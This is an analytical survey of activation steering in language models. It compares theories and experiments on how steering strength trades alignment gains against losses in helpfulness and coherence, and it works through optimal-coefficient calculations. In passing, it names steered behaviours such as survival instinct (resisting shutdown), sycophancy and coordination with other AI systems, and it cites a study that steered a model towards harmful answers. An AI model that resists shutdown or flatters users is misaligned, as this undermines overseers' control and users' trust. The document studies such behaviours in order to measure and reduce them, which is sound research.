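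Unlike Theorem 2, the second-order formula estimates the average loss, so it can support the claim that small vectors reduce helpfulness only slightly. But it assumes that the noise has no preferred direction. Suppose the vector also lowers the correct answer's logit, relative to all the others, by a steady 0.05 per unit of coefficient. In the example, this bias adds a loss of about 1 percentage point per unit. At any coefficient below 2, that is more than the quadratic loss, even though the bias is only a quarter as large as the noise.

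### Chance level at large coefficients

Theorem 2 gives no lower bound on helpfulness as the coefficient grows, but measured scores on multiple-choice tests level off. Wolf and colleagues explain this in Corollary 2, where they state that average helpfulness on questions with N possible answers approaches a limit of at most 1/N.

At a very large coefficient, the original logits no longer matter, and nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the largest Xᵢ. The correct answer is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has the largest Xᵢ on one question in N. Its probability approaches 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, so its average probability approaches 1/N, which is 25% with four options.

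Wolf and colleagues describe the model in this limit as "uniformly random", which is misleading. Under their assumptions, the model puts almost all its probability on one of the four letters for each question, and that letter is wrong about three times in four. The average probability of the correct answer can't distinguish this from an even spread over the letters, because it is about one in four in both cases.

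A real transformer falls to chance accuracy differently, because it rescales the last hidden state before computing the logits. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that, as the coefficient grows, the output approaches a fixed distribution that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. The model then gives A, B, C and D the same probabilities on every question, so its average score is 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

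In both accounts, helpfulness must depart from the parabola as it falls toward chance level, so a quadratic law can hold only when the steering strength is near zero.

### What Wolf and colleagues measured

Wolf and colleagues checked the noise assumption on MMLU questions with Llama 2 13B and its chat version. For each question they took the ten most likely tokens, which together usually held over 90% of the probability, and measured how steering changed each token's logit relative to the correct answer's. Pooled over questions, the changes were roughly normally distributed, and their standard deviation grew linearly with the coefficient. This gave λσ = 0.5 for the chat model and, for the base model, 0.2 with the racism vectors and 0.1 with the harm vectors.

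These figures describe the change in each other answer's logit minus the change in the correct answer's, so they include noise from both logits. If the noise is independent, the standard deviation for a single logit is smaller by a factor of √2, which makes s about 0.35 for the chat model and 0.14 or 0.07 for the base model. In the four-choice example, a coefficient of 2.5 would then reduce helpfulness by 0.4 of a percentage point at the lowest noise level and by about 8 points at the highest. The highest noise level is five times the lowest, which makes the curvature 25 times as large.

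The histograms support part of the assumption by showing that the changes go both ways, but a steady bias of 0.05 per unit would be hard to see in a distribution several times as wide. Pooling also hides whether the changes are independent within each question.

The main helpfulness test used 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects (international law, medical genetics and high school computer science) and the same steering vectors as the alignment experiments. In all the panels, the score peaked near r = 0, fell on both sides, and approached 25% at large coefficients. At a coefficient of 2.5, where the alignment score had already changed sign, the paper describes the loss as "still not too great". Computing probabilities over the full vocabulary instead of the four answer letters gave similar curves, as did sampling complete answers and scoring their accuracy. The paper also repeats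 the full-vocabulary test on Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version.

The paper fits the formula of Theorem 2 to the international law scores and reports values of λσβ from 0.33 to 0.66. It describes these as in accordance with the 0.1 to 0.4 estimated directly from the noise, but the ranges barely overlap. For the base model, the direct estimate is at most 0.16. Since the loss depends on the square of λσβ, even the lowest fitted value implies at least four times the curvature. The direct estimate is probably also too high, which would make the true gap larger. It sets β to 0.8, the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, although β is the *smaller* of two averages. Helpfulness may therefore have fallen faster than random noise would predict. The comparison is rough, though, because the fit treats an upper bound as the curve itself.

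The coding test covered only the chat version of Llama 2 13B, steered with the harmfulness and racism vectors. Its HumanEval score was highest when r was near zero and fell by different amounts on the two sides. Wolf and colleagues say that their bounds capture this asymmetry. But Theorem 2 contains r only as r², so it gives the same value for r and −r. Individual questions that the theorem doesn't cover can be asymmetric, but under the noise assumption the asymmetry is equally likely to be in either direction.

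These are small tests. Wolf and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, and all the experiments together take at most four hours on two graphics processors. The tests cover only three of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 100 questions per subject are too few to determine the shape of the curve where it matters most.

The data show that helpfulness falls slowly at first and then faster, which fits a parabola and many other curves. The second-order formula shows why the data don't identify the curve more precisely. Suppose the true loss is 3 points at r = 2.5. At r = 1.25, a quadratic law predicts a loss of 0.8 points and a linear law predicts 1.5. If every question resembles the example, random first-order effects leave an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in an average over 100 questions, nearly as large as the difference between the two predictions.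 These effects also tilt the measured curve and can easily move its peak half a unit away from zero.

### A quadratic law without random noise

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a different reason to expect a quadratic loss. It measures cost as cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. In a simplified network with perfect training, cross-entropy is already as low as it can be on the training text. At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero in every direction, so a small step in any direction raises the loss only to second order. Theorem 3.8 of that paper gives the increase as

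½ · V · r² + smaller terms,

where V is the average variance, over the model's own predictions, of the amount by which steering changes each token's logit. This argument needs no randomness in the vector. Any linear gain on some tokens matches a linear loss on others, because a perfectly trained model is calibrated.

The experiments behind it are also much larger. They cover eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and estimate the change in cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, cross-entropy rose in a U-shape around zero steering strength, then levelled off. I think this is the best evidence that the loss is roughly quadratic near zero, at least for predicting ordinary text.

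The quadratic argument for cross-entropy doesn't carry over directly to Wolf and colleagues' measure of helpfulness, the average probability of the correct answer. If steering makes the calibrated model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 overconfident, raising the probability of its top answer to 0.8, cross-entropy gets worse. But the average probability of the correct answer rises from 0.52 to 0.58, even though the model's top answer to every question stays the same. A vector that changes a model's confidence can therefore have a linear effect on this measure while its effect on cross-entropy stays quadratic. Real models are also imperfectly trained, and safety training may have moved a chat model away from the minimum for web text.

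### The curvature depends on the vector

Even where a quadratic law holds, one number can't describe a model's sensitivity to steering, because sensitivity depends on the direction of the steering vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as the average squared change in the hidden state along directions that steering was not meant to affect. For an added vector r·v, this equals r² · vᵀΣv, where the matrix Σ determines how much a change in each direction counts. They estimate Σ from the model's hidden states on ordinary text, so changes along directions the model uses heavily count for more. They argue that methods that weight all directions equally misjudge the damage.

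The square in this formula is part of the definition of damage, so the evidence for a quadratic fall depends on whether damage predicts lost accuracy. In Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, damage and accuracy had a correlation stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. If accuracy falls in proportion to damage, it falls in proportion to r². But the correlation doesn't establish that proportionality, since almost any steadily falling curve produces a correlation this strong over a limited range.

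Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how much curvature varies between directions. They computed second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for four behaviours at three layers each. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest ranged from 50 to 3,727 and was highest in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the 15 directions with the highest curvature from a steering vector barely changed its direction or length, but lowered the upper limit on its curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4.

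Their loss measures the target behaviour on the first token of the answer to 12 prompts, not helpfulness on unrelated questions. They attribute the sharp directions mainly to later layers amplifying small changes. This amplification should affect other tasks too, but they didn't test it on exam questions. If they are right, two almost identical vectors can reduce helpfulness by quite different amounts, and a value of λσβ from one vector is of little use for another.

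### When the two directions cost different amounts

Under a pure r² law, adding a vector would cause the same loss as subtracting it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in two models, including Qwen2.5 7B, the coherence of generated text collapsed at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when the vector amplified an extreme persona than when it pushed the model towards neutral behaviour. This held for all six personas. But the collapse happens under fairly strong steering, where the asymmetry could come from third-order terms or a linear one, so it doesn't rule out a parabola close to zero.

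Xu and colleagues fit capability with a curve that allows for such differences. They assume that a model works best on hidden states like those that arose in training, and that steering moves the state along a line out of this region. Capability then decays with distance from the points where the line meets the region, at rates that can differ between the two directions. Capability need not peak exactly at r = 0, and the decay need not be quadratic.

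A consistent bias would weaken the case for small vectors more than asymmetry at large ones would. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that steering one behaviour changes others in systematic and highly asymmetric ways, which is hard to reconcile with random noise. When a vector consistently pushes an unrelated ability in one direction, averaging over questions doesn't remove the linear term. The loss is then proportional to the coefficient even when the coefficient is small, so halving the vector only halves the loss.

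## What happens when the steering vector is large?

A large steering vector influences the output more than the prompt does. The text becomes repetitive, drifts off topic and eventually stops making sense. The linear gain and quadratic loss of Theorems 1 and 2 no longer apply, because normalisation inside the model limits the vector's effect and hidden states move away from those that occurred in training. Two papers from February 2026 present theories that cover the whole range of strengths. They mostly agree with Wolf and colleagues at strengths near zero, but not on whether a strongly steered model stays aligned.

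### Normalisation limits the push

A transformer normalises the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward layer, and again before the output matrix. Llama models do this by dividing the state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplying each entry by a learned weight. Each layer's input therefore depends on the state's direction but not its length.

Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the hidden state, and let ρ be the relative strength. After normalisation to length 1, the steered state has a component of ρ/√(1 + ρ²) along the steering vector and 1/√(1 + ρ²) along its original direction.

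| Relative strength ρ | Along the steering vector | Along the original state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When the relative strength ρ is small, normalisation alone makes the component along the steering vector grow in proportion to ρ, while the component along the original state shrinks by only about ρ²/2. When ρ is large, more steering mainly erases the prompt. Raising ρ from 2 to 10 adds about 0.1 to the steering component and removes more than three quarters of what was left of the original state.

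This calculation leaves out the layers between the steering step and the output, which don't respond proportionally either. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) added random disturbances to the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. Disturbances of 0.0001 times the size of the state accumulated from layer to layer, as a linear calculation predicts. At 0.01 times, the layers instead absorbed part of the disturbance. According to the paper, normalisation, attention and saturating activation functions pull the state back towards typical values. Both sizes are far below the relative strength of 0.20 that Raj used, but a steering vector is not a random direction, so the layers may absorb less of it.

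Researchers call this resistance to small disturbances an activation plateau, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) treats it as a sign that models correct errors in their own hidden states. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions within which hidden states produce very similar outputs. On a single prompt, the output might therefore change little as the vector grows, then change a lot when the hidden state crosses into another region. Averaging over many prompts would smooth out these jumps, which may be why Wolf and colleagues still measured a linear change in the logits.

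### Hidden states that no prompt produces

Training prepares a model's later layers for the hidden states that real text produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector gives, with probability 1, a state that no prompt could have produced. This holds for any nonzero coefficient, even one too small to have a visible effect. Such a state is therefore not necessarily harmful, and the harm must depend on how far it is from those the later layers were trained on.

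How far steering can move a model's internal state before it leaves the region the model normally uses depends on the shape of that region. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested models on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and compared two ways of moving a state from one answer to another. Moving it along a curved surface fitted to the model's states changed the output smoothly, through neighbouring answers in order. Ordinary steering, which moves the state in a straight line, gave outputs far from those the model produces without intervention.

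The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, show why a straight line causes trouble. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Tuesday lies 10% of the radius inside the circle, but the midpoint from Monday to Thursday lies 78% inside, near the centre and far from any day. For short moves, the gap between the line and the circle grows with the square of the distance moved, so this geometry also makes the loss quadratic at first.

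### Which words gain and which lose

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the effect of steering at every strength for a very simple model of language. Concepts are sets of words that don't overlap, and each context contains words from only one concept. A word is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from any other concept. The network, which has no layers, stores one freely adjustable vector per context and multiplies it by an output matrix. It has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

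The steering vector is the mean difference between contexts that show the target concept and contexts that don't. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the first kind of context minus its average after the second. M is positive for words of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Steering with coefficient r then gives

p(z, r) ∝ p(z) · exp(r·M(z)),

where p(z) is the probability without steering. The next table applies this to an invented model with four possible first words, steered towards refusal. "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" belong to the target concept.

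| Word | M | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 5% | 14% | 29% | 65% | 95% |
| Unfortunately | 1 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 26% | 5% |
| The | 0 | 30% | 30% | 24% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Sure | −1 | 50% | 31% | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the model's predictions. Steering keeps raising that average, so it eventually exceeds the M of every word except those with the highest M. "Unfortunately" peaks at 33% near r = 1.2 and then falls as "Sorry" gains probability, even though both are refusals. "The" peaks much earlier, near r = 0.3. In general, only words with the highest M rise throughout, only those with the lowest M fall throughout, and all others rise and then fall (Theorem 3.3 of the paper). Words outside the target concept always peak before words inside it.

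The total probability of the target concept never falls. Theorem 3.6 expresses it as a tanh curve whose horizontal axis may be stretched unevenly. In the example, the total rises from 20% to 62%, 91% and 99.8% at coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, and its log-odds climb by a nearly constant 1.9 per unit, much as in Theorem 1. A concept whose words all have lower M than every other word falls throughout. Concepts that contain neither the highest nor the lowest M lose all their probability at both extremes. (The discussion after the theorem has them returning to their unsteered probability, but the limit in the theorem itself is zero.)

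As the steering vector grows, cross-entropy in the simplified network rises quadratically at first, then linearly without limit. In a real transformer it levels off, because normalisation keeps the output of every later layer bounded. The growing vector therefore outweighs everything else, until the prompt no longer affects the prediction.

The experiments cover a one-layer GPT and ten larger models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with twelve target concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. Most of the words that dominate at high strength rise and then fall in probability, as predicted. At a coefficient of 200, the likeliest next words included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "murderous" for evil. Steering at early layers fits the theory less well and often makes unrelated words more likely.

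The evidence for the concept curve is weaker. At each steering coefficient, a second language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and the curve was mostly S-shaped. But the judge was instructed to count any word linked to the concept, "even if it does not make sense", so a high score at a large coefficient shows that the right words are present, not that the model behaves as intended. The judge also mistakenly counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil when the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, which produced a false early peak. Stricter instructions removed most of that peak.

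### The activation-manifold account

Xu and colleagues call the region of familiar hidden states the activation manifold and assume that it is a low-dimensional surface. Each state has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how reliably the later layers can process it and which never rises with distance from the manifold. For positive coefficients, they write the average validity as

D(r) = (1 + (r − r₀)²/L)^(−p).

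Here r₀ is the coefficient at which the steered state is closest to the manifold, L sets how far one can steer before validity drops much, and p sets how fast it drops after that. Negative coefficients have their own values of r₀, L and p.

Xu and colleagues separate the target behaviour from general capability by measuring the probabilities a model assigns to two prepared answers to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They define utility as the combined probability of the two answers, and preference as the positive answer's share of it. If steering changes the two probabilities from 2% and 1% to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference rises from 67% to 90% while utility falls from 3% to 1%. The weakness of this measure is that utility also falls when the model starts writing a different but equally good review.

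They then fit these two formulas:

preference log-odds = (a·r + b) · D(r) + c

utility log-odds = b′ · D(r) + c′

Near r₀, validity is close to 1, so preference log-odds rise almost linearly and utility falls quadratically. Further out, r·D(r) behaves like r^(1 − 2p), so the change in preference depends on p. If p is above one half, preference rises, peaks and returns to the baseline c. If p is exactly one half, preference levels off, and if p is below one half, it keeps rising.

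The utility formula fits as closely as the preference formula, explaining at least 97% of the variation for mean-difference vectors in both models. Small weight changes produced curves of much the same shape, so the decline isn't specific to adding vectors. The curves were less reliable when Xu and colleagues fitted them on one set of questions and used them to predict results on another. The utility curves had an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.97 in five of six tests, but only 0.37 in the sixth. The preference curves did worse, with R² ranging from 0.99 down to −0.14. A negative R² means the curve predicts less well than a flat line at the average.

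A good fit also isn't evidence that a manifold exists, because a model could follow this curve just by rescaling its hidden states. For a choice between two one-word answers, the normalisation calculation at the start of this section gives the same preference formula, with p equal to one half and L equal to the squared length of the hidden state. If the steering vector isn't at right angles to the hidden state, the peak moves away from zero, and r₀ accounts for this shift.

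Moving steered states back towards the manifold provides better evidence for it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on a language model's hidden states. The researchers steered the base version of Llama 8B with sparse-autoencoder features, then used the diffusion model to make each steered state more typical. This produced more fluent text than steering alone at the same level of the target concept. The comparison covers a range of coefficients, so the correction must do more than weaken the vector.

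### Where the theories disagree

| Strength | | Wolf and colleagues | *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Alignment | Score rises almost linearly if it starts near zero | Odds of the target concept grow roughly exponentially | Log-odds rise linearly |
| | Cost | Helpfulness falls quadratically | Cross-entropy rises quadratically | Utility falls quadratically from a peak that may not be at zero |
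| Middle | Alignment | Score flattens as it nears +1 | Concept total keeps rising, but most of its words peak and fall | Log-odds rise more slowly |
| | Cost | Helpfulness keeps falling towards chance | Cross-entropy departs from the parabola | Utility keeps falling, then more slowly |
| Large | Alignment | Score approaches +1 | In a transformer, settles at a value that doesn't depend on the prompt | Returns to baseline, levels off or keeps rising, depending on p |
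| | Cost | Helpfulness is at chance or below | In a transformer, cross-entropy levels off | Utility levels off |

All three theories support a linear gain at small strengths, though the gain is linear in the score for Wolf and colleagues and in the log-odds for the other two. The loss is quadratic in all three, except that Xu and colleagues allow a linear change at zero strength. In some of Xu and colleagues' tests, a little steering in one direction or the other raised utility.

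The disagreement about large steering strengths matters more for safety. If alignment keeps rising with strength, a developer who cares only about preventing harm can steer as hard as needed and accept a useless model. But if it eventually falls back to its baseline, steering too hard loses the alignment as well as the helpfulness.

Measuring the log-odds between two fixed one-word answers at very large positive and negative coefficients would separate these predictions. Under Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, the two values keep moving apart as the coefficients grow. In a transformer with Llama's kind of normalisation, reversing a very large vector reverses the sign of every logit, so the log-odds should settle at opposite values, such as +2 and −2. If validity decays with p above one half in both directions, they should settle at the same value. Bigelow and colleagues found a drift back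 towards chance, which counts against unlimited growth but doesn't distinguish between the other two outcomes, because a vector that barely separates "Yes" from "No" at the output would also end near chance.

### How the text breaks down

When the prediction no longer depends on the preceding text, the model can't build a sentence. If it always picks the most likely word, it repeats that word over and over. If it samples, it produces a list of words related to the target concept, with no grammar and no connection to the question.

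The stricter judging instructions in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* include examples of this kind of degenerate text. The judge should count "blood guilt cruel punish hurt abuse revenge" as evil, but not "sorrow tears cold roses gold laughter child smile". So even under the stricter instructions, a string of violent words counts as successful steering. Sometimes the concept disappears from the text too, because the most likely token is a full stop or a dash.

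Repetition can start well before this extreme. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), steering suppresses the continuations that the model would normally prefer, and the model may start repeating itself instead. In the paper's tests, the target behaviour levelled off as steering strength increased, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply beyond the chosen strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3.6 27B, a much larger model than those behind the two theories. With uniform steering, larger coefficients moved the hidden states further and raised cross-entropy, and a judge rated the text less coherent.

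Increasing the steering strength can abruptly make a model incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5 27B towards harmful behaviour at its first 16 layers and scored the coherence of its answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 to 100. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, scoring above 50, but only one was harmful. At strength 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and at strength 5 only four were. Any useful strength would therefore have to lie between 1 and 3.

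## How much steering is worth its cost?

If alignment rises in proportion to the steering coefficient and helpfulness falls with its square, a short calculation gives the best amount of steering. Wolf and colleagues argue for small vectors but don't calculate how small. The best amount depends on how many wrong answers a developer would accept to prevent a harmful one, which no experiment can settle. A developer can instead set a capability budget, the largest acceptable loss of benchmark accuracy, and choose the setting with the strongest effect within it. Raj tested this approach in four models. With a budget of 3 percentage points, most of the chosen settings stayed within it on new questions, but accuracy on arithmetic problems, which the budget didn't cover, fell by 10 points on average.

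### The best coefficient

Suppose a coefficient of r raises the alignment score by a·r and lowers helpfulness by k·r². To compare the two, one needs a weight w, the amount of alignment score that one unit of helpfulness is worth. The net benefit is

a·r − w·k·r²,

which peaks at

r = a/(2wk).

At this coefficient the weighted loss is half the gain. At twice this coefficient they are equal, and steering any further makes the model worse overall than not steering it at all.

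In the earlier examples, a model that starts at an alignment score of −0.5, with Δλ = 1, gains about 0.375 per unit of coefficient at first. Accuracy on the four-choice question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time falls by about 3 percentage points at a coefficient of 2.5, so k is about 0.005. If w is 20, the best coefficient is 0.375/(2 × 20 × 0.005), or about 1.9. At that coefficient, the alignment score rises by 0.70 and helpfulness falls by 1.8 percentage points. Weighted by 20, the loss is 0.35, so the net benefit is 0.35.

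In this model, if a is positive, the gain from steering exceeds the weighted loss when the coefficient is small enough, however large w is. This is because halving the coefficient halves the gain but quarters the loss. At r = 0.1 in the example, the gain is 0.0375 and the weighted loss is 0.001.

This no longer holds if the vector also has a steady bias against correct answers. The bias in the earlier example lowers helpfulness by an extra b = 0.01 per unit of coefficient, which reduces the best coefficient from 1.9 to (a − wb)/(2wk), or 0.9. If w is above 37.5, no positive coefficient is worth using. A developer therefore has to check each vector for such a bias.

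### Models that start near either extreme

The gain is only roughly linear, so the curve from the proof of Theorem 1 gives a better estimate than a straight line. The next table keeps Δλ = 1, k = 0.005 and w = 20, and assumes the alignment score equals the theorem's lower bound.

| Score without steering | Best coefficient | Score at that coefficient | Helpfulness lost | Steering pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
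| −0.99 | 0.05 | −0.99 | Almost nothing | 0.1 |
| −0.50 | 2.0 | +0.43 | 2.1 points | 3.7 |
| 0 | 1.5 | +0.63 | 1.1 points | 3.0 |
| +0.90 | 0.35 | +0.93 | 0.1 points | 0.7 |

The worthwhile range shrinks at both ends because the alignment curve is nearly flat there, so the value of *a* is very small. The model that starts at −0.99 needs a coefficient of 5.3 to reach a score of zero, and the quadratic formula predicts a loss of 14 points of helpfulness at that coefficient. With *w* = 20, that loss counts for almost three times as much as the 0.99 gain in score.

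If w is 2 instead of 20, the best coefficient for this model rises from 0.05 to 7.7, and the predicted loss is 30 points. The quadratic formula isn't reliable at such a large coefficient, so the exact numbers mean little. But they show that for requests the model nearly always complies with, the choice is between hardly steering and steering very hard.

### What the weight stands for

A weight of 20 is easier to judge in terms of individual answers. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Raising the alignment score by 0.2, which raises the probability of an aligned answer by 0.1, turns 100 harmful answers into aligned ones. Lowering helpfulness by 1 percentage point makes 9,990 more answers to ordinary questions wrong. At w = 20 these two changes cancel out, which means that one harmful answer is treated as being as bad as about 100 wrong ones.

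If one request in a hundred is harmful, the same judgement gives a weight of about 2. So w depends on the share of harmful requests, which a developer can measure, and on a moral judgement about how bad each kind of failure is. People will reasonably disagree about that judgement, and it should vary with how the model is used. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose may do as much harm as many of the answers that safety training is meant to prevent.

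Wolf and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only very small vectors, for which the gain exceeds the loss in helpfulness at any weight w. Without a value for w, their theory can't establish how large a vector can be before steering stops being worthwhile.

### From a weight to a budget

A capability budget replaces the weight with a limit. The developer decides that accuracy may fall by at most, say, 3 points and takes the most effective coefficient that meets this condition. If the loss is k·r², the largest allowed coefficient is the square root of the budget divided by k. For the model that starts at −0.5, this gives:

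| Budget | Largest coefficient | Alignment score | Weight at which this coefficient is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.4 | +0.16 | 34 |
| 3 points | 2.4 | +0.59 | 13 |
| 5 points | 3.2 | +0.77 | 6 |

Each extra point of budget adds less alignment than the one before. The last column shows that choosing a budget still involves a value judgement. A developer who allows a loss of 1 point implicitly values helpfulness more than five times as highly as one who allows 5 points. Still, most people find it easier to say how much accuracy they can lose than to put a number on how bad a harmful answer is.

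Wolf and colleagues did not set a budget in advance. They judged the MMLU loss modest at a coefficient of 2.5, where the alignment score had become positive for every behaviour they tested. They do not report the size of the loss, but their fitted values of λσβ allow a rough estimate. For a question that the model answers correctly half the time, the formula in Theorem 2 falls by 7 to 20 percentage points between r = 0 and r = 2.5. Even a 7-point loss would exceed a budget of 5 points. A score just above zero is also a low standard for safety, since the model still gives a misaligned answer almost half the time.

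### How Raj chose each setting

Raj steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven target behaviours were sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct (resisting shutdown), myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later) and coordination with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, giving 56 cases for each budget.

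Each behaviour had separate sets of questions for making the steering vector, choosing the layer and coefficient, and running the final test. These sets contained 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy, and 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility.

Raj chose the layer first, looking only at the target behaviour. Raj scanned every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1 to find the region with the largest effect, then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of nine neighbouring layers and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions.

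Raj measured accuracy only after choosing the layer, and only at that layer, using about 1,500 questions each from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text). A coefficient met the budget if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within it on all three benchmarks. Raj then took the coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour among those that met the budget. A coefficient of zero, meaning no steering, was always an option.

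Raj changed nothing after that and ran the final test on new questions for both the behaviour and the three benchmarks. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and if the loss in accuracy again stayed within the budget on every benchmark.

### How many settings survived

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived the final test | Share of nonzero cases | Share of all 56 cases |
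|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The effects on behaviour carried over well. Across the 109 different nonzero settings, the gain on the final test had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the gain on the questions used for selection. The average gain in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the final ones, which is a rise of about 0.25 in alignment score. (Roughly half the settings push a model in a direction that no developer would want, such as towards more hallucination, so "alignment" is a loose term here.)

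Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept the loss of accuracy within the budget. The benchmarks are too small to show that most of the settings really lose more than a point. If a coefficient changes whether the answer is right on 4% of questions, with as many answers becoming right as becoming wrong, the 95% interval on 1,500 questions reaches about 1 point either side of the measured change. The coefficient would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on each benchmark, even though its true effect on accuracy is zero. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may partly explain why so few settings met the budget.

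Under the 3-point budget, noise matters much less, and the survival rate nearly doubles. Only three more settings survive when the budget rises from 3 to 5 points. In this study, 3 points was the smallest of the three budgets at which the procedure usually worked, but that isn't a general recommendation for developers, because results varied by model. At 3 points, survival ranged from 8 of 14 settings in Mistral to 12 of 14 in Qwen2.5, yet Mistral had done best under the 1-point budget, with 4 of 5.

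The benchmark that limited the coefficient also differed between models. It was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag in the other three models. A developer who, like Wolf and colleagues, measured only MMLU of the three benchmarks could therefore have missed the largest loss.

### Random vectors bring no gain

Steering a model strongly in any direction disturbs it, so the gains might have had little to do with the learned vectors. Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 vectors of each kind.

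The learned vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the target behaviour, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same norm. Shuffled vectors, made from the same examples with the positive and negative labels swapped at random, also had an average effect of about 0.001. For the remaining control, Raj scaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did. Their average effect was about 0.003.

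This last comparison is the most relevant to the optimum because the learned and random vectors disturb unrelated prompts equally, but only the learned one changes the target behaviour. In the formula for the best coefficient, the vector's direction determines *a*, while any large enough vector reduces helpfulness.

The shuffled vectors vary widely around their averages, and only 72.5% of learned vectors beat the top 2.5% of their shuffled counterparts. This spread is expected, because randomly swapping labels can leave a vector that still points partly towards the behaviour or partly away from it, and these effects cancel in the average.

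### Losses that the budget didn't cover

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two tasks that were not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by 6.63%.

The GSM8K figure is uncertain. Raj used the same 64 problems throughout, so each problem is worth 1.6 points, and the loss was distinguishable from sampling error in only 14 of the 56 settings. A larger loss than on the three protected benchmarks is still plausible, because on those the model only chooses between prepared answers, while GSM8K requires a long worked solution, over which small losses add up.

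Both losses tended to grow with relative strength, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for WikiText-2 log-likelihood. A high relative strength is therefore a useful warning sign even when the protected benchmarks show no damage.

Steering one behaviour can also change others. Raj fixed relative strength at 0.20 and steered each behaviour in turn while measuring the other six, at seven depths in each model. The probabilities of the other behaviours changed by about 0.036 on average when steering at 42% of the model's depth, and by between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. The similarity of two steering vectors somewhat predicted the sign of the change (correlation 0.29), but not its size.

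Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral responded best to steering at the depth with the most spillover. Raj usually selected layer 13 in those models, at 42% of the depth. Choosing a layer for its effect on behaviour may therefore mean choosing one with large side effects. A slightly less effective layer might offer a better trade-off, but Raj did not compare the loss of helpfulness at different layers.

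### Does the gain carry over to real answers?

Raj measured the gains above by asking the models to choose between two answers. The gains were smaller on new kinds of question. When Raj built a sycophancy vector from questions about politics and tested it on questions about language research, or the reverse, it still shifted answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. But vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject typically had less than half as much effect on the other. Hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where 7 of 8 had a clear effect in the intended direction.

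Free-form answers were a harder test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored answers to 24 prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, with no labels showing which answers came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

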